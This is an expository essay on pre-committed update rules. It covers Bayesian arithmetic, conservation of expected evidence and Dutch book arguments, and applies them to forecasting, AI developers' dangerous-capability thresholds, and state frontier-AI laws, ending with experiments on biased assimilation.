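# Pre-committed update rules against selective reading of evidence in forecasting and AI safety thresholds

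## What it means to fix an update in advance

A pre-committed update rule is a statement, made before seeing a piece of evidence, of how that evidence will change a belief or what action it will trigger. For example, a forecaster might write "if the trial fails, I will halve my estimate," or an artificial intelligence (AI) developer might promise to hold back a model if it reaches a given score on a test of dangerous abilities. The purpose of such a rule is to settle what a result means before anyone knows whether it will be welcome.

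Suppose a developer has spent months building a model and expects it to be safe. Shortly before release, staff test whether the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, and it scores far higher than anyone predicted. One engineer points out that the questions look like textbook exercises, so the model may have memorised the answers. A colleague adds that real laboratory work takes manual skill, which a written test cannot measure. The team agrees that the test is unrepresentative and releases the model. Both objections could well be correct, but they applied just as much a week earlier, when nobody raised them, and probably nobody would have raised them if the score had been low.

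### Where selective reading enters

The team in this example has read the evidence selectively, meaning that it chose which evidence counted, how much it counted or when to stop looking according to whether it favoured a preferred conclusion. Selective reading does not require lying. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), argued that people are more likely to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. If that is right, the room for selective reading depends on how many reasonable-sounding objections are available after the result comes in, and a complicated test of a new technology offers many.

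The crudest way to read evidence selectively is to choose which evidence counts. A developer that runs a dozen tests can call the one with an unwelcome result a pilot and leave it out of the summary, without arguing that the result was wrong.

Deciding how strongly a result counts is subtler, because the result stays on the record and only its weight changes. Edwards and Smith (1996) started from the idea, by then widely accepted among psychologists, that people tend to take arguments at face value when they fit their prior beliefs and to scrutinise them when they don't. In the example above, the high score prompted a seminar, while a low score would have gone straight into the release documents.

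Fixing an update in advance also means deciding when to stop looking. In a study described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. Because this kind of wait has no natural end, people can stop when they like the result and wait longer when they don't. A developer has the same freedom when it decides whether to rerun a test that gave an alarming result.

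Extra scrutiny of an unwelcome result is sometimes justified. If fifty earlier tests suggested that a model was safe and the fifty-first suggests otherwise, the new test may be broken, and it is sensible to check. Selective reading is hard to catch because it looks like due care to observers, and often to the team itself. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know how the team would have treated an equally surprising result in the other direction. If the team writes down beforehand how far it trusts the test, it answers that question before it has any reason to slant the answer.

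### Observation, belief and action

A pre-committed update rule can fix an observation, a change in belief and an action, but few rules fix all three. A forecasting rule usually specifies how an observation will change a belief, but not what action to take. For example, a forecaster might commit to the rule "if the model scores above 60% on this test, I will raise my probability that it can help a novice build a weapon from 10% to 25%." Safety thresholds usually link an observation to an action without stating a probability, as in "if the model scores above 60%, we will not release it without stronger safeguards."

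A rule can commit a developer to an action at a given test score without recording what the developer would take that score to mean. People who disagree about the meaning can then still agree on the response, and they don't have to settle their disagreement just before a launch. But if the score comes in and the safeguards turn out to be expensive, the developer has no record of what it thought the score would show, so the question of whether the test really indicates danger is open again.

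To see what it takes to fix the belief as well, one needs a little probability theory. The *prior* is the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before seeing some evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule connects them, and it is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds:

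posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the prior probability that a model can help a novice build a weapon is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A test then gives an alarming result that is three times as likely if the model has this ability as if it lacks it. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

The same arithmetic shows how much selective reading can change the posterior. If the team decides after seeing the alarming result that a dangerous model was only 1.2 times as likely as a safe one to produce it, the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the posterior is about 12%. Throwing the result out amounts to using a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the posterior at 10%. The team might also run the test again, independently of the first run, and get a reassuring result that is half as likely if the model has the ability. If the team counts both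 runs, the combined ratio is 3 × ½, the odds are 1.5 to 9, and the posterior is about 14%. If it counts only the second, the odds are 0.5 to 9 and the posterior is about 5%.

So a team can apply Bayes's rule correctly and still end up anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending on choices it makes after seeing the results. Bayes's rule combines a prior with a likelihood ratio, but it doesn't provide either. Someone has to judge how much more likely the result is under one hypothesis than under the other, and a pre-committed update rule requires them to do this before the result can influence their judgement. A rule that fixes the likelihood ratio but not the number of runs narrows the 5% to 25% range but doesn't eliminate it.

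### If-then commitments

The best-known practical use of the idea is in AI developers' *safety frameworks*, which are published policies on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. Most frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Each threshold comes with an *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place.

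Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, worked through one such commitment in detail. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI through his spouse.

Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still also want to. A model that could advise a novice step by step would remove that protection. He therefore set the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the actor has a college education,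 perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%.

If a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice. This is hard because users can often "jailbreak" a model, or persuade it to answer dangerous requests it was trained to refuse. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

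Much of the appeal of such a commitment is that people can sign it without agreeing on how likely the dangerous ability is to arrive soon. Someone who puts the chance at 1% expects the commitment to require little beyond running tests, while someone who puts it at 50% expects it to bring in important protections before long. Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between two camps in a polarised debate, and it does seem a better starting point than asking either camp to give up its prior.

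The "if" in the commitment refers to a capability, but a developer can't observe a capability directly, only test results. The ideal test, as Karnofsky describes it, would give ordinary people basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, a developer could instead have people carry out analogous laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, though this is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert take the model's place and advise novices over chat, to find out which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, and most testing when Karnofsky wrote was of this simple sort.

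Because the simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task, failing one is stronger evidence than passing one. A model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but a model that passes may or may not be one. As an invented example, suppose that 95% of models with the dangerous ability would pass the quiz, as would 60% of models without it. With a prior of 10%, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 1%, while a pass raises it only to about 15%.

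Karnofsky also lists reasons to doubt both low and high test results. A model that seems to lack an ability might show it with different prompts, further training or better tools. A model that seems to have the ability might be relying on brittle memorisation of similar tasks. Both are real problems with testing and the kind of reasonable justification Kunda had in mind. A developer that cites memorisation to doubt high scores but never cites poor prompting to doubt low ones is reading the evidence selectively, even if everything it writes is true.

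In the model card (the technical summary published with a release) for its Claude 3 models, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic explained that it had set the bar on its misuse tests relatively low. If a model crossed the bar, Anthropic would consult experts and review transcripts to determine whether the model posed a true risk or "the thresholds are too conservative". This is a defensible way to design an alarm that is easy to run, but it fixes in advance only which result prompts a review, not how to interpret that result. Anthropic was also suspicious of good results. The largest Claude 3 model did worse on some tests of biological design, and Anthropic took this as a hint that its testers had failed to draw out the model's full ability. None of the scores crossed the thresholds that time, so nobody had to decide whether the thresholds were too conservative.

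A partial remedy is to leave a buffer, so that the safeguards come into force when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the dangerous ability, not only when it clearly has it. If a result is doubtful, any mistake is then more likely to be on the side of caution. The rule still needs a definition of "close".

### From voluntary policies to published rules

Anthropic announced the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Karnofsky had warned that voluntary promises alone were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and in 2026 developers did drop some of their commitments.

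By then several legislatures had begun to require developers at least to publish a framework. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its framework duties apply to developers that build the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million (the text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe how they define and assess the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, while proposals in the US Congress have yet to become law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in the country to require large developers to hire independent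 auditors. Its framework and audit duties begin in 2028.

These laws still leave developers room to read evidence selectively. California lets each company choose its own thresholds and change them, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has followed its own published framework and does not judge whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards are good enough. A vague framework is therefore easy to comply with. These laws make it harder to abandon a rule quietly, but they do not ensure that the rule is precise enough to constrain anyone.

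They also come into force while much of the relevant evidence is still missing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Early action may therefore entrench measures that do not work, while late action may leave society exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents California's law as an attempt to ease the dilemma by getting companies to produce and disclose more evidence. More disclosure will help only if somebody can read the evidence without favouring the conclusion they hoped for. Do rules fixed in advance limit selective reading, and do they still work when the evidence is late, incomplete, or open to opposite readings by honest people?

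## Theory: what a fixed rule can and cannot guarantee

Before seeing evidence, a person can list the posteriors it might lead to. The average of these posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior. Selective reading breaks this law of probability, called *conservation of expected evidence*, and an observer can sometimes detect the violation before any evidence arrives.

The proof takes two lines. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Since E either appears or doesn't:

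P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The left-hand side is the prior, and the right-hand side of the second line is the weighted average of the two possible posteriors.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model can help a novice build a weapon. Its test raises an alarm for 60% of models with this ability and 20% of models without it. The chance of an alarm is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. An alarm raises the probability that the model has the ability to 0.06 / 0.24, or 25%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.04 / 0.76, or 5.3%. The table compares a developer that counts both results with two developers that each count only one and stay at 10% after the other.

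| What the developer counts | After an alarm (24% chance) | After a clean result (76% chance) | Expected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 25% | 5.3% | 10% |
| Alarms only | 25% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Clean results only | 10% | 5.3% | 6.4% |

The developer in the bottom row expects to be more reassured after the test than before it, whatever the model is like. If the developer had grounds for expecting that, it should already be more reassured.

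Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) illustrates the law with seventeenth-century witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, wrote in 1631 that accusers took both an evil life and a good life as proof of guilt, since witches pretend to be virtuous. They also took a woman's guilt as proven whether or not she was afraid in prison. But if a good life makes it more probable that a woman is a witch, a bad life has to make it less probable. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only half of this reasoning and might have found it plausible, while Spee heard enough confessions to compare the halves. Outsiders who watch a developer explain away one alarm are in the same position as someone who followed one trial. Yudkowsky says this kind of reasoning is why scientists write down their predictions in advance, a practice that preregistration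 makes formal.

The law also implies that a strongly expected result can't change a forecaster's probability much. In the example, the likely clean result lowers the probability by less than 5 points, while the unlikely alarm raises it by 15. A long list of passed tests is therefore weak evidence of safety if the developer was nearly certain beforehand that its model would pass them.

Small distortions add up over repeated tests. In five independent runs, a model with the dangerous ability would typically produce three alarms and two clean results. A developer that counted all five would raise its estimate of the probability that the model has the ability from 10% to about 43%. One that found a reason to discard each alarm would end up below 3%, and its estimate would keep falling with further runs.

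Checking the average posterior catches bias but not updates that are too small. A developer that always moves its estimate half as far as it should, to 17.5% after an alarm and 7.6% after a clean result, still has an expected posterior of 10%. Showing that this is a mistake requires an argument for moving the full distance.

### Why the update should follow a plan

The standard view among Bayesians is that people should update by *conditionalization*, which means that after learning E, their new probability of H should equal their old P(H | E). In the example, the probability should move to 25% after an alarm and 5.3% after a clean result. Philosophers have defended this rule with one argument about betting and another about accuracy.

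The betting argument uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Paul Teller published the version for updating in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis, as *Dutch book arguments and consistency* recounts. It works against anyone who plans to depart from conditionalization. Suppose that the developer plans to play down any alarm and move only to 12%. A bookmaker who knows the plan can proceed as follows:

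1. Before the test, he sells the developer a ticket for $25 that pays $100 if the model has the dangerous ability. If the test comes back clean, they cancel the sale. The price is fair, because the developer currently puts the probability given an alarm at 25%.
2. He also sells it a ticket for $3.12 that pays $13 if there is an alarm. This is fair too, since 24% of $13 is $3.12.
3. If there is an alarm, he buys back the first ticket for $12, which is what the developer now thinks it is worth.

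After an alarm, the developer loses $13 on the first ticket and collects $13 on the second, so its net loss is the $3.12 it paid for the second. After a clean result, the first sale is cancelled and the second ticket is worthless, so the developer again loses $3.12. The loss is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. If the developer planned to overreact, the bookmaker could reverse the bets.

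The argument holds even without a real bookmaker, because the developer's present opinions and its plan put different values on the same ticket in the same circumstances, and the loss is the difference between those values. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, also states the converse, that nobody can construct a Dutch book against a person who plans to conditionalize.

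Some people don't think that betting losses have much to do with good reasoning. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argued from accuracy instead. One simple way to score a probability is to count the truth as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and take the squared distance between the probability and the truth. Let p stand for P(H | E). Someone who announces the probability q after seeing E can expect, by their own present lights, a penalty of

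p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, and the second is smallest when q equals p. So the plan with the lowest expected penalty is to announce P(H | E).

In the running example, a developer that ignores the test has an expected penalty of 0.0900. Counting only clean results lowers this to 0.0883, counting only alarms to 0.0846, and counting both to 0.0829. A selective reader can therefore still expect to learn something, but dismissing alarms loses about three times as much accuracy as dismissing clean results, because an alarm is more informative than a clean result.

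Greaves and Wallace proved the result for a family of scores, under conditions that they defend separately. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* requires, roughly, that anyone who holds a set of probabilities should expect them to score better than any others.

Both arguments start from the prior and likelihoods a person already has, so the theorems guarantee only that a plan fits those opinions. If the opinions are foolish, conditionalization will consistently carry the error into later beliefs. A developer that gives danger a prior of one in a billion and sticks to its plan will dismiss almost any alarm, yet no bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss.

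Pettigrew points to another gap, which is that the arguments in their standard form assume a plan gives exactly one posterior for each possible result. He imagines a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns, and who gives Panama City 60% and Pensacola 20%. If she learns that it hit Florida, where only these two of the four towns are, conditionalization gives 75% and 25%. But she might have a plan that permits either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%, and her permitted posteriors can still average out to her prior. Pettigrew finds that one of the four arguments he examines requires the assumption, and that whether the others succeed depends on what replaces it.

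People often prefer to state a range in a pre-committed update rule. A forecaster might promise to move to "somewhere between 20% and 30%" after an alarm. Settling the exact figure by coin toss would add some noise but no bias, whereas if the forecaster picks it after seeing the result, the range leaves room for selective reading.

### Foreseeable changes of mind

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he called *reflection*. If a person supposes that tomorrow they will give H a probability of 25%, then on that supposition they should give it 25% today. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow.

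*Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains that van Fraassen defended the reflection principle with a Dutch book argument. He tied it to the unusual view that someone who says "I give this 10%" is making a commitment, not describing their state of mind. If he is right, a forecaster who states a number has already promised something about future updates, and a pre-committed update rule makes that promise explicit.

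Critics replied with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would derange him. He expected to believe, for a while, that he should steer towards the rocks. Adopting that opinion in advance because he foresaw it would have been absurd, and he sensibly had his crew tie him to the mast. Van Fraassen (1995) took up these cases in a later defence that did not rely on Dutch books.

The developer that counts only clean results has a similar problem. Its probability is 10% today, but anyone who knows its habits can work out that it will average 6.4% after the test. The developer should act on this before the test, and the right response depends on why its staff will doubt alarms. If they will know more by then and their doubts will be well founded, it should lower its estimate now. If the doubts will come from an approaching launch date, it should stay at 10% and bind itself to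 a rule.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to his own opinions about existential catastrophe from AI. He first pointed out that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, people can predict the direction in which they will update without violating conservation of expected evidence. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The 1% chance that their confidence will fall by 99 percentage points balances the 99% chance that it will rise by one.

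Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They will probably become more worried, since their estimate has an 80% chance of rising 8 points, but it also has a 20% chance of falling 32 points.

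Now suppose the same person can't take the distant prospect seriously, and says they would put the probability of catastrophe at only 20% even if GPT-6 were scary smart. This gives an overall figure of 18%. They would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. When it does, they find that their probability is 50% after all, and they have sold for $30 a ticket they now value at $50. They had expected a model like this but hadn't worked out how they would respond to it.

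He thought he had made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of developing sufficiently advanced AI systems by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, the probability of catastrophe he implicitly expected to assign once such systems existed. On reflection, he expected to be much more worried than that once machines could outdo people at science and strategy. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards.

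A conditional forecast can expose this kind of inconsistency before the condition comes true. Carlsmith notes a limit on how much more worried people can expect to become: nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will later grow by a factor of *x*. If a sceptic at 1% saw more than a 10% chance of reaching 10%, their expected posterior would already be above 1%, even if every other path led to zero. A reader of the essay applied similar reasoning to people whose views swing back and forth. A consistent Bayesian would see no more than about a half-percent chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times, so someone who expects to do this is being inconsistent.

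Still, worry can rise steadily without anyone having made a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. They give a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put the risk of death at 8%. They will probably see no sign at the one-mile mark, and the risk will then rise to 10%. They can expect this rise without raising their estimate now, because it is balanced by a 20% chance that they will see the sign and the risk will fall to zero. But if they pass the mark and put the risk at 50%, either they have learned something unexpected about the river or the 8% was never their real opinion.

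Carlsmith treats the choice between trusting one's present self and one's future self as a judgement call. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today because of that. On AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more. That is reasonable for a writer with no commercial stake. The case for deferring to later judgement is weaker for a company close to a launch, because it will have more evidence but also a stronger wish to read that evidence as favouring the launch.

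### What a plan cannot do

If conditionalization is the right way to update, an ideal Bayesian seems to have no use for a pre-committed update rule, because it can trust its later self completely. Its prior and likelihoods determine what each result means, and it would act on them when the result came in. Pettigrew lists another argument for conditionalization that makes the same point about decisions: people who face a choice after learning something should expect to choose best if they have conditionalized.

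The arguments for conditionalization don't show that a rational person needs a plan for updating. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* concedes that someone who picks new probabilities only after learning the evidence is not open to a Dutch book, however they pick them. The bookmaker has to know the plan to choose his bets. According to Kvanvig (1994), in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, van Fraassen held that people can be rational without following any rule for revising beliefs, but that if they do follow one, it must be Bayesian. Kvanvig thinks van Fraassen's case against non-Bayesian rules is unsound and his wider position untenable.

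The case for committing in advance therefore has to rest on facts about people. Most people are not ideal reasoners, and if Kunda's account of motivated reasoning is correct, they can depart a long way from their earlier standards without noticing. Other people also have to rely on their decisions. Nobody can tell what a developer without a plan will do after an alarm, which protects the developer from the bookmaker but leaves the public without information it wants.

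A more practical difficulty is that a plan can't cover evidence that nobody imagined. Pettigrew says the standard arguments assume that a person will learn something with certainty, that it will be one item on a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and that the person already has an opinion about every item. He thinks these assumptions hold when someone reads a clear instrument or asks an expert a yes-or-no question. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, points out that the betting theorems apply only if any two different things the person might learn are incompatible. Without this condition, people who don't conditionalize can avoid a guaranteed loss.

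Tests of AI models easily violate the condition. A developer might plan to triple the odds that a model is dangerous if the model scores above 60%, then learn both that the model did and that the test questions had been on the internet for a year. The leak makes a high score nearly as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If the developer had foreseen a leak, it would have listed that case separately. If its prior gave an event zero probability, conditionalizing on that event is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

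A rule can include a line for "anything else". No one can attach a likelihood ratio to that line, but the rule can still specify who decides what the surprise means and what the developer will do in the meantime. Carlsmith similarly warns individuals against clinging to an old estimate merely to look consistent, and suggests that people who find they were badly wrong should just say "oops". A pre-committed update rule should leave room for that, and can at least require the person to admit the error openly and record what changed.

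A plan can cover a result but give it the wrong weight. If a developer fixes a likelihood ratio of 3 and the true ratio is close to 1, an alarm will raise its estimate from 10% to 25% when the estimate should barely change. The developer will repeat this error every time it applies the rule, whereas with selective reading someone might at least notice the mistake.

Part of the answer is to calculate the ratio instead of guessing it. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) shows how to do this for a statistical test with a preset threshold. The strength of the evidence from crossing the threshold is the chance of crossing it if there is a real effect, divided by the chance of crossing it if there isn't. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a test that detects a real effect 75% of the time has a ratio of 15, and one that detects it 25% of the time has a ratio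 of 5. A developer could estimate the ratio for its own test by trying it on models known to have or lack an ability, although it may not have many such models.

This ratio is an average over all results beyond the threshold, and a result that barely crosses it is weaker evidence than one that crosses by a wide margin. Bayarri and colleagues calculate that, under reasonable assumptions, a finding right at the conventional 5% significance level raises the odds of a real effect by a factor of about 2.5 at most. A rule with a single threshold therefore gives too much weight to narrow crossings and too little to wide ones. The rule's author can reduce this problem by fixing a separate ratio for each of several score bands.

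Errors made before the result is known are also not chosen to suit it, so over many tests they should fall on both sides, whereas errors made afterwards tend to favour the preferred conclusion. But this holds only if the person who sets the ratio or the threshold can't foresee the score. A developer whose informal trials suggest a score of about 55% can publish a threshold of 65% and pass by scoring below it. The developer has then read the evidence selectively before the official test, and the rule makes the outcome look more impartial than it was.

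The threshold should be set before anyone has been able to try the model on similar questions, or by an outsider with no stake in the result. If a rule allows corrections for a faulty test, the person who decides whether the test was faulty should not know the score. An engineer who knows about leaked questions but not the result can judge the leak on its merits.

### Rules and discretion

The best-known economic argument for fixed rules over case-by-case judgement comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which considers governments that mean well and reason correctly. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. If people build there anyway, the government will find it worthwhile to put up dams to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It would have done better to ban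 building at the start, even though protecting the houses is the right choice once they are there.

The problem arises because other people anticipate the government's later decision and act on it, even though no one misreads the evidence. The same thing could happen inside an AI developer. If product teams expect managers to find a way to release a model after an alarm, they have little reason to prepare stronger safeguards. When the alarm comes, the safeguards are still months away, and a lenient reading of the test begins to look sensible. A firm rule would have changed what the teams did before the alarm.

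Discretion does better when a decision depends on facts that turn up late. Suppose the correct posterior, given everything known on the day, typically differs from what the rule prescribes by 10 percentage points in either direction. A team with discretion knows the late facts, but its preferences lower its estimate. If they lower it by 5 points, the team's squared error is 25, against 100 for the rule. If they lower it by 15, the team's squared error is 225 and the rule is more accurate. By this measure, the rule is better whenever the team's bias is larger than the typical gap between the rule's estimate and the correct posterior.

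The case for a fixed rule over discretion is stronger when the evidence is of a familiar kind and when the decision-maker has a lot to gain from one answer. Dangerous-capability testing is difficult because the unfamiliar evidence favors discretion while the large commercial stakes favor a rule, and the theory doesn't establish which matters more. A developer could use both, committing in advance to how it will interpret the tests it understands well and leaving the unfamiliar ones to someone who doesn't profit from the launch.

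### From belief to action

A posterior doesn't tell a developer what to do until it brings in the stakes. In the simplest case, a safeguard is worth having if

probability of danger × harm averted > cost of the safeguard

If the safeguard costs 1 unit and would avert a harm of 20, the developer should adopt it whenever the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. If the safeguard would avert only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 10%. A published numerical risk threshold is the result of this kind of calculation, which makes it convenient to use but doesn't show the judgements about costs and harms behind it. A developer that wants a high threshold can get one by assuming, without saying so, that safeguards are expensive, and doesn't need to dispute any test results.

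In the running example, the inequality favors adopting the safeguard whatever a single test shows. The developer's probability starts at 10% and moves to 25% after an alarm or 5.3% after a clean result, all of which are above the 5% threshold. Running the test once is therefore a waste of money if this decision is the only reason for it. Two independent clean results would lower the probability to 2.7%, and the developer could then drop the safeguard. A good rule would therefore require the safeguard unless two clean runs come in, and would fix how the developer counts any alarms along the way.

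That last clause is essential because a model with the dangerous ability still gets a clean result 40% of the time. A developer that ignores alarms therefore needs only five runs on average to collect two clean ones. Bayarri and colleagues describe an extreme version of this in science. Researchers who could keep collecting data forever, without accounting for it, would be certain to eventually reject any true null hypothesis (that there is no effect).

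They also show that this problem doesn't arise for a person who multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the data. The decision to stop at a certain point changes the probability of the data by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the factor cancels out of the ratio. A rule for updating beliefs can therefore leave the number of runs open if it counts every run, but a rule that depends only on whether the latest run was clean has to fix the number.

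A fixed rule can also fail when no result arrives. Under the rule "if the test raises an alarm, adopt the safeguard", a developer can release the model without the safeguard if the test is late, broken or never run, because the condition hasn't been met. A missing result then has the same effect as a clean one, which gives anyone who fears an alarm a reason not to test.

The inequality suggests a better default. If a result is missing for reasons unrelated to danger, the probability of danger stays at the prior. In the example the prior is 10%, above the 5% threshold, so the developer should adopt the safeguard until it has evidence that justifies going without. If the prior were 3%, the developer should go without the safeguard until evidence justified adopting it. The rule has to state the default and a date after which a result counts as missing.

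A developer's silence may itself be evidence to outsiders. If half of developers never run the test, for innocent reasons, and the rest publish every clean result but only half of their alarms, a developer with a dangerous model stays silent 65% of the time and one with a harmless model 55% of the time. An outsider who hears nothing should then raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 12%. The change is small because most silent developers never ran the test. If nearly every developer ran it, silence would be almost as worrying as an alarm.

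Having several tests to choose from causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly indicating that the model is safe. The chance that all five detect the danger is 0.8^5, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one result is falsely reassuring, even though each test is fairly good. A developer that decides which test was the most realistic after seeing the results can then choose that one.

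Suppose each test also gives a clean result for 80% of harmless models. If the developer names one test in advance and it comes back clean, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter. The probability of danger falls from 10% to 2.7%, and the developer doesn't need the safeguard. If the developer instead runs all five tests and reports only that at least one was clean, the ratio is 0.67 divided by almost 1, so the probability falls only to 7% and the safeguard stays. If an outsider then discovers that the other four tests all raised alarms, the probability of danger rises to 88%. The clean result is the same in all three cases, but its meaning depends on how the developer came to report it.

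Naming the tests in advance removes the choice of which to report, but the developer still has to say how it will combine the results. If any one alarm triggers the safeguard, a harmless model will trigger it 67% of the time, and a dangerous model will avoid it just as often if one clean result is enough to avoid it. The cost-harm inequality determines how many alarms should trigger the safeguard. With a prior of 10%, two alarms out of five leave the probability at 2.7% and three raise it to 31%, so at a threshold of 5% the developer should apply the safeguard after three. If the harm were 50 instead of 20, the threshold would be 2% and two alarms would be enough.

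These figures hold only if the tests are independent, and tests of the same model rarely are. If all five consist of written questions and written answers understate what the model can do, all five may miss the danger. Five clean results may then provide little more evidence than one, and a rule that multiplies their likelihood ratios will make the developer far too confident.

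## Controlled experiments on committing to criteria first

The case for committing in advance depends on how people treat evidence they dislike. In the best-known experiment on this, from 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked out 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each of these 48 students read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. The experimenters varied which research method went with which result, so neither side always had the better study.

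The students rated how well each study was done, from −8 to 8. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) report the original averages alongside those from their exact replication, which they ran online in 2014 with 118 people.

| Study rated | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the death penalty deters | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
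| Found that it doesn't deter | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Both times, each side thought the study it agreed with was the better one. Lord, Ross and Lepper called this *biased assimilation*: people accept evidence that suits their view and discount equally good evidence that doesn't. A few years later, Vallone, Ross and Lepper wrote in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* that participants in the original experiment had used the studies' obvious limitations to discount a result only when it conflicted with their beliefs. Edwards and Smith later found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with and look harder for ways to refute them.

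Some of this extra scrutiny may be justified, but the 1979 students also reported twice how far each study had moved them. After seeing only the headline result of the study against deterrence, supporters said they had moved 0.7 points away from the death penalty. After reading about the method, the criticisms and the replies, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points towards it. This fits Kunda's claim that people need a respectable justification before they can believe what they want, since the details gave them plenty of possible justifications. The pattern was less clear in the replication, where supporters hardly moved after seeing the unwelcome headline.

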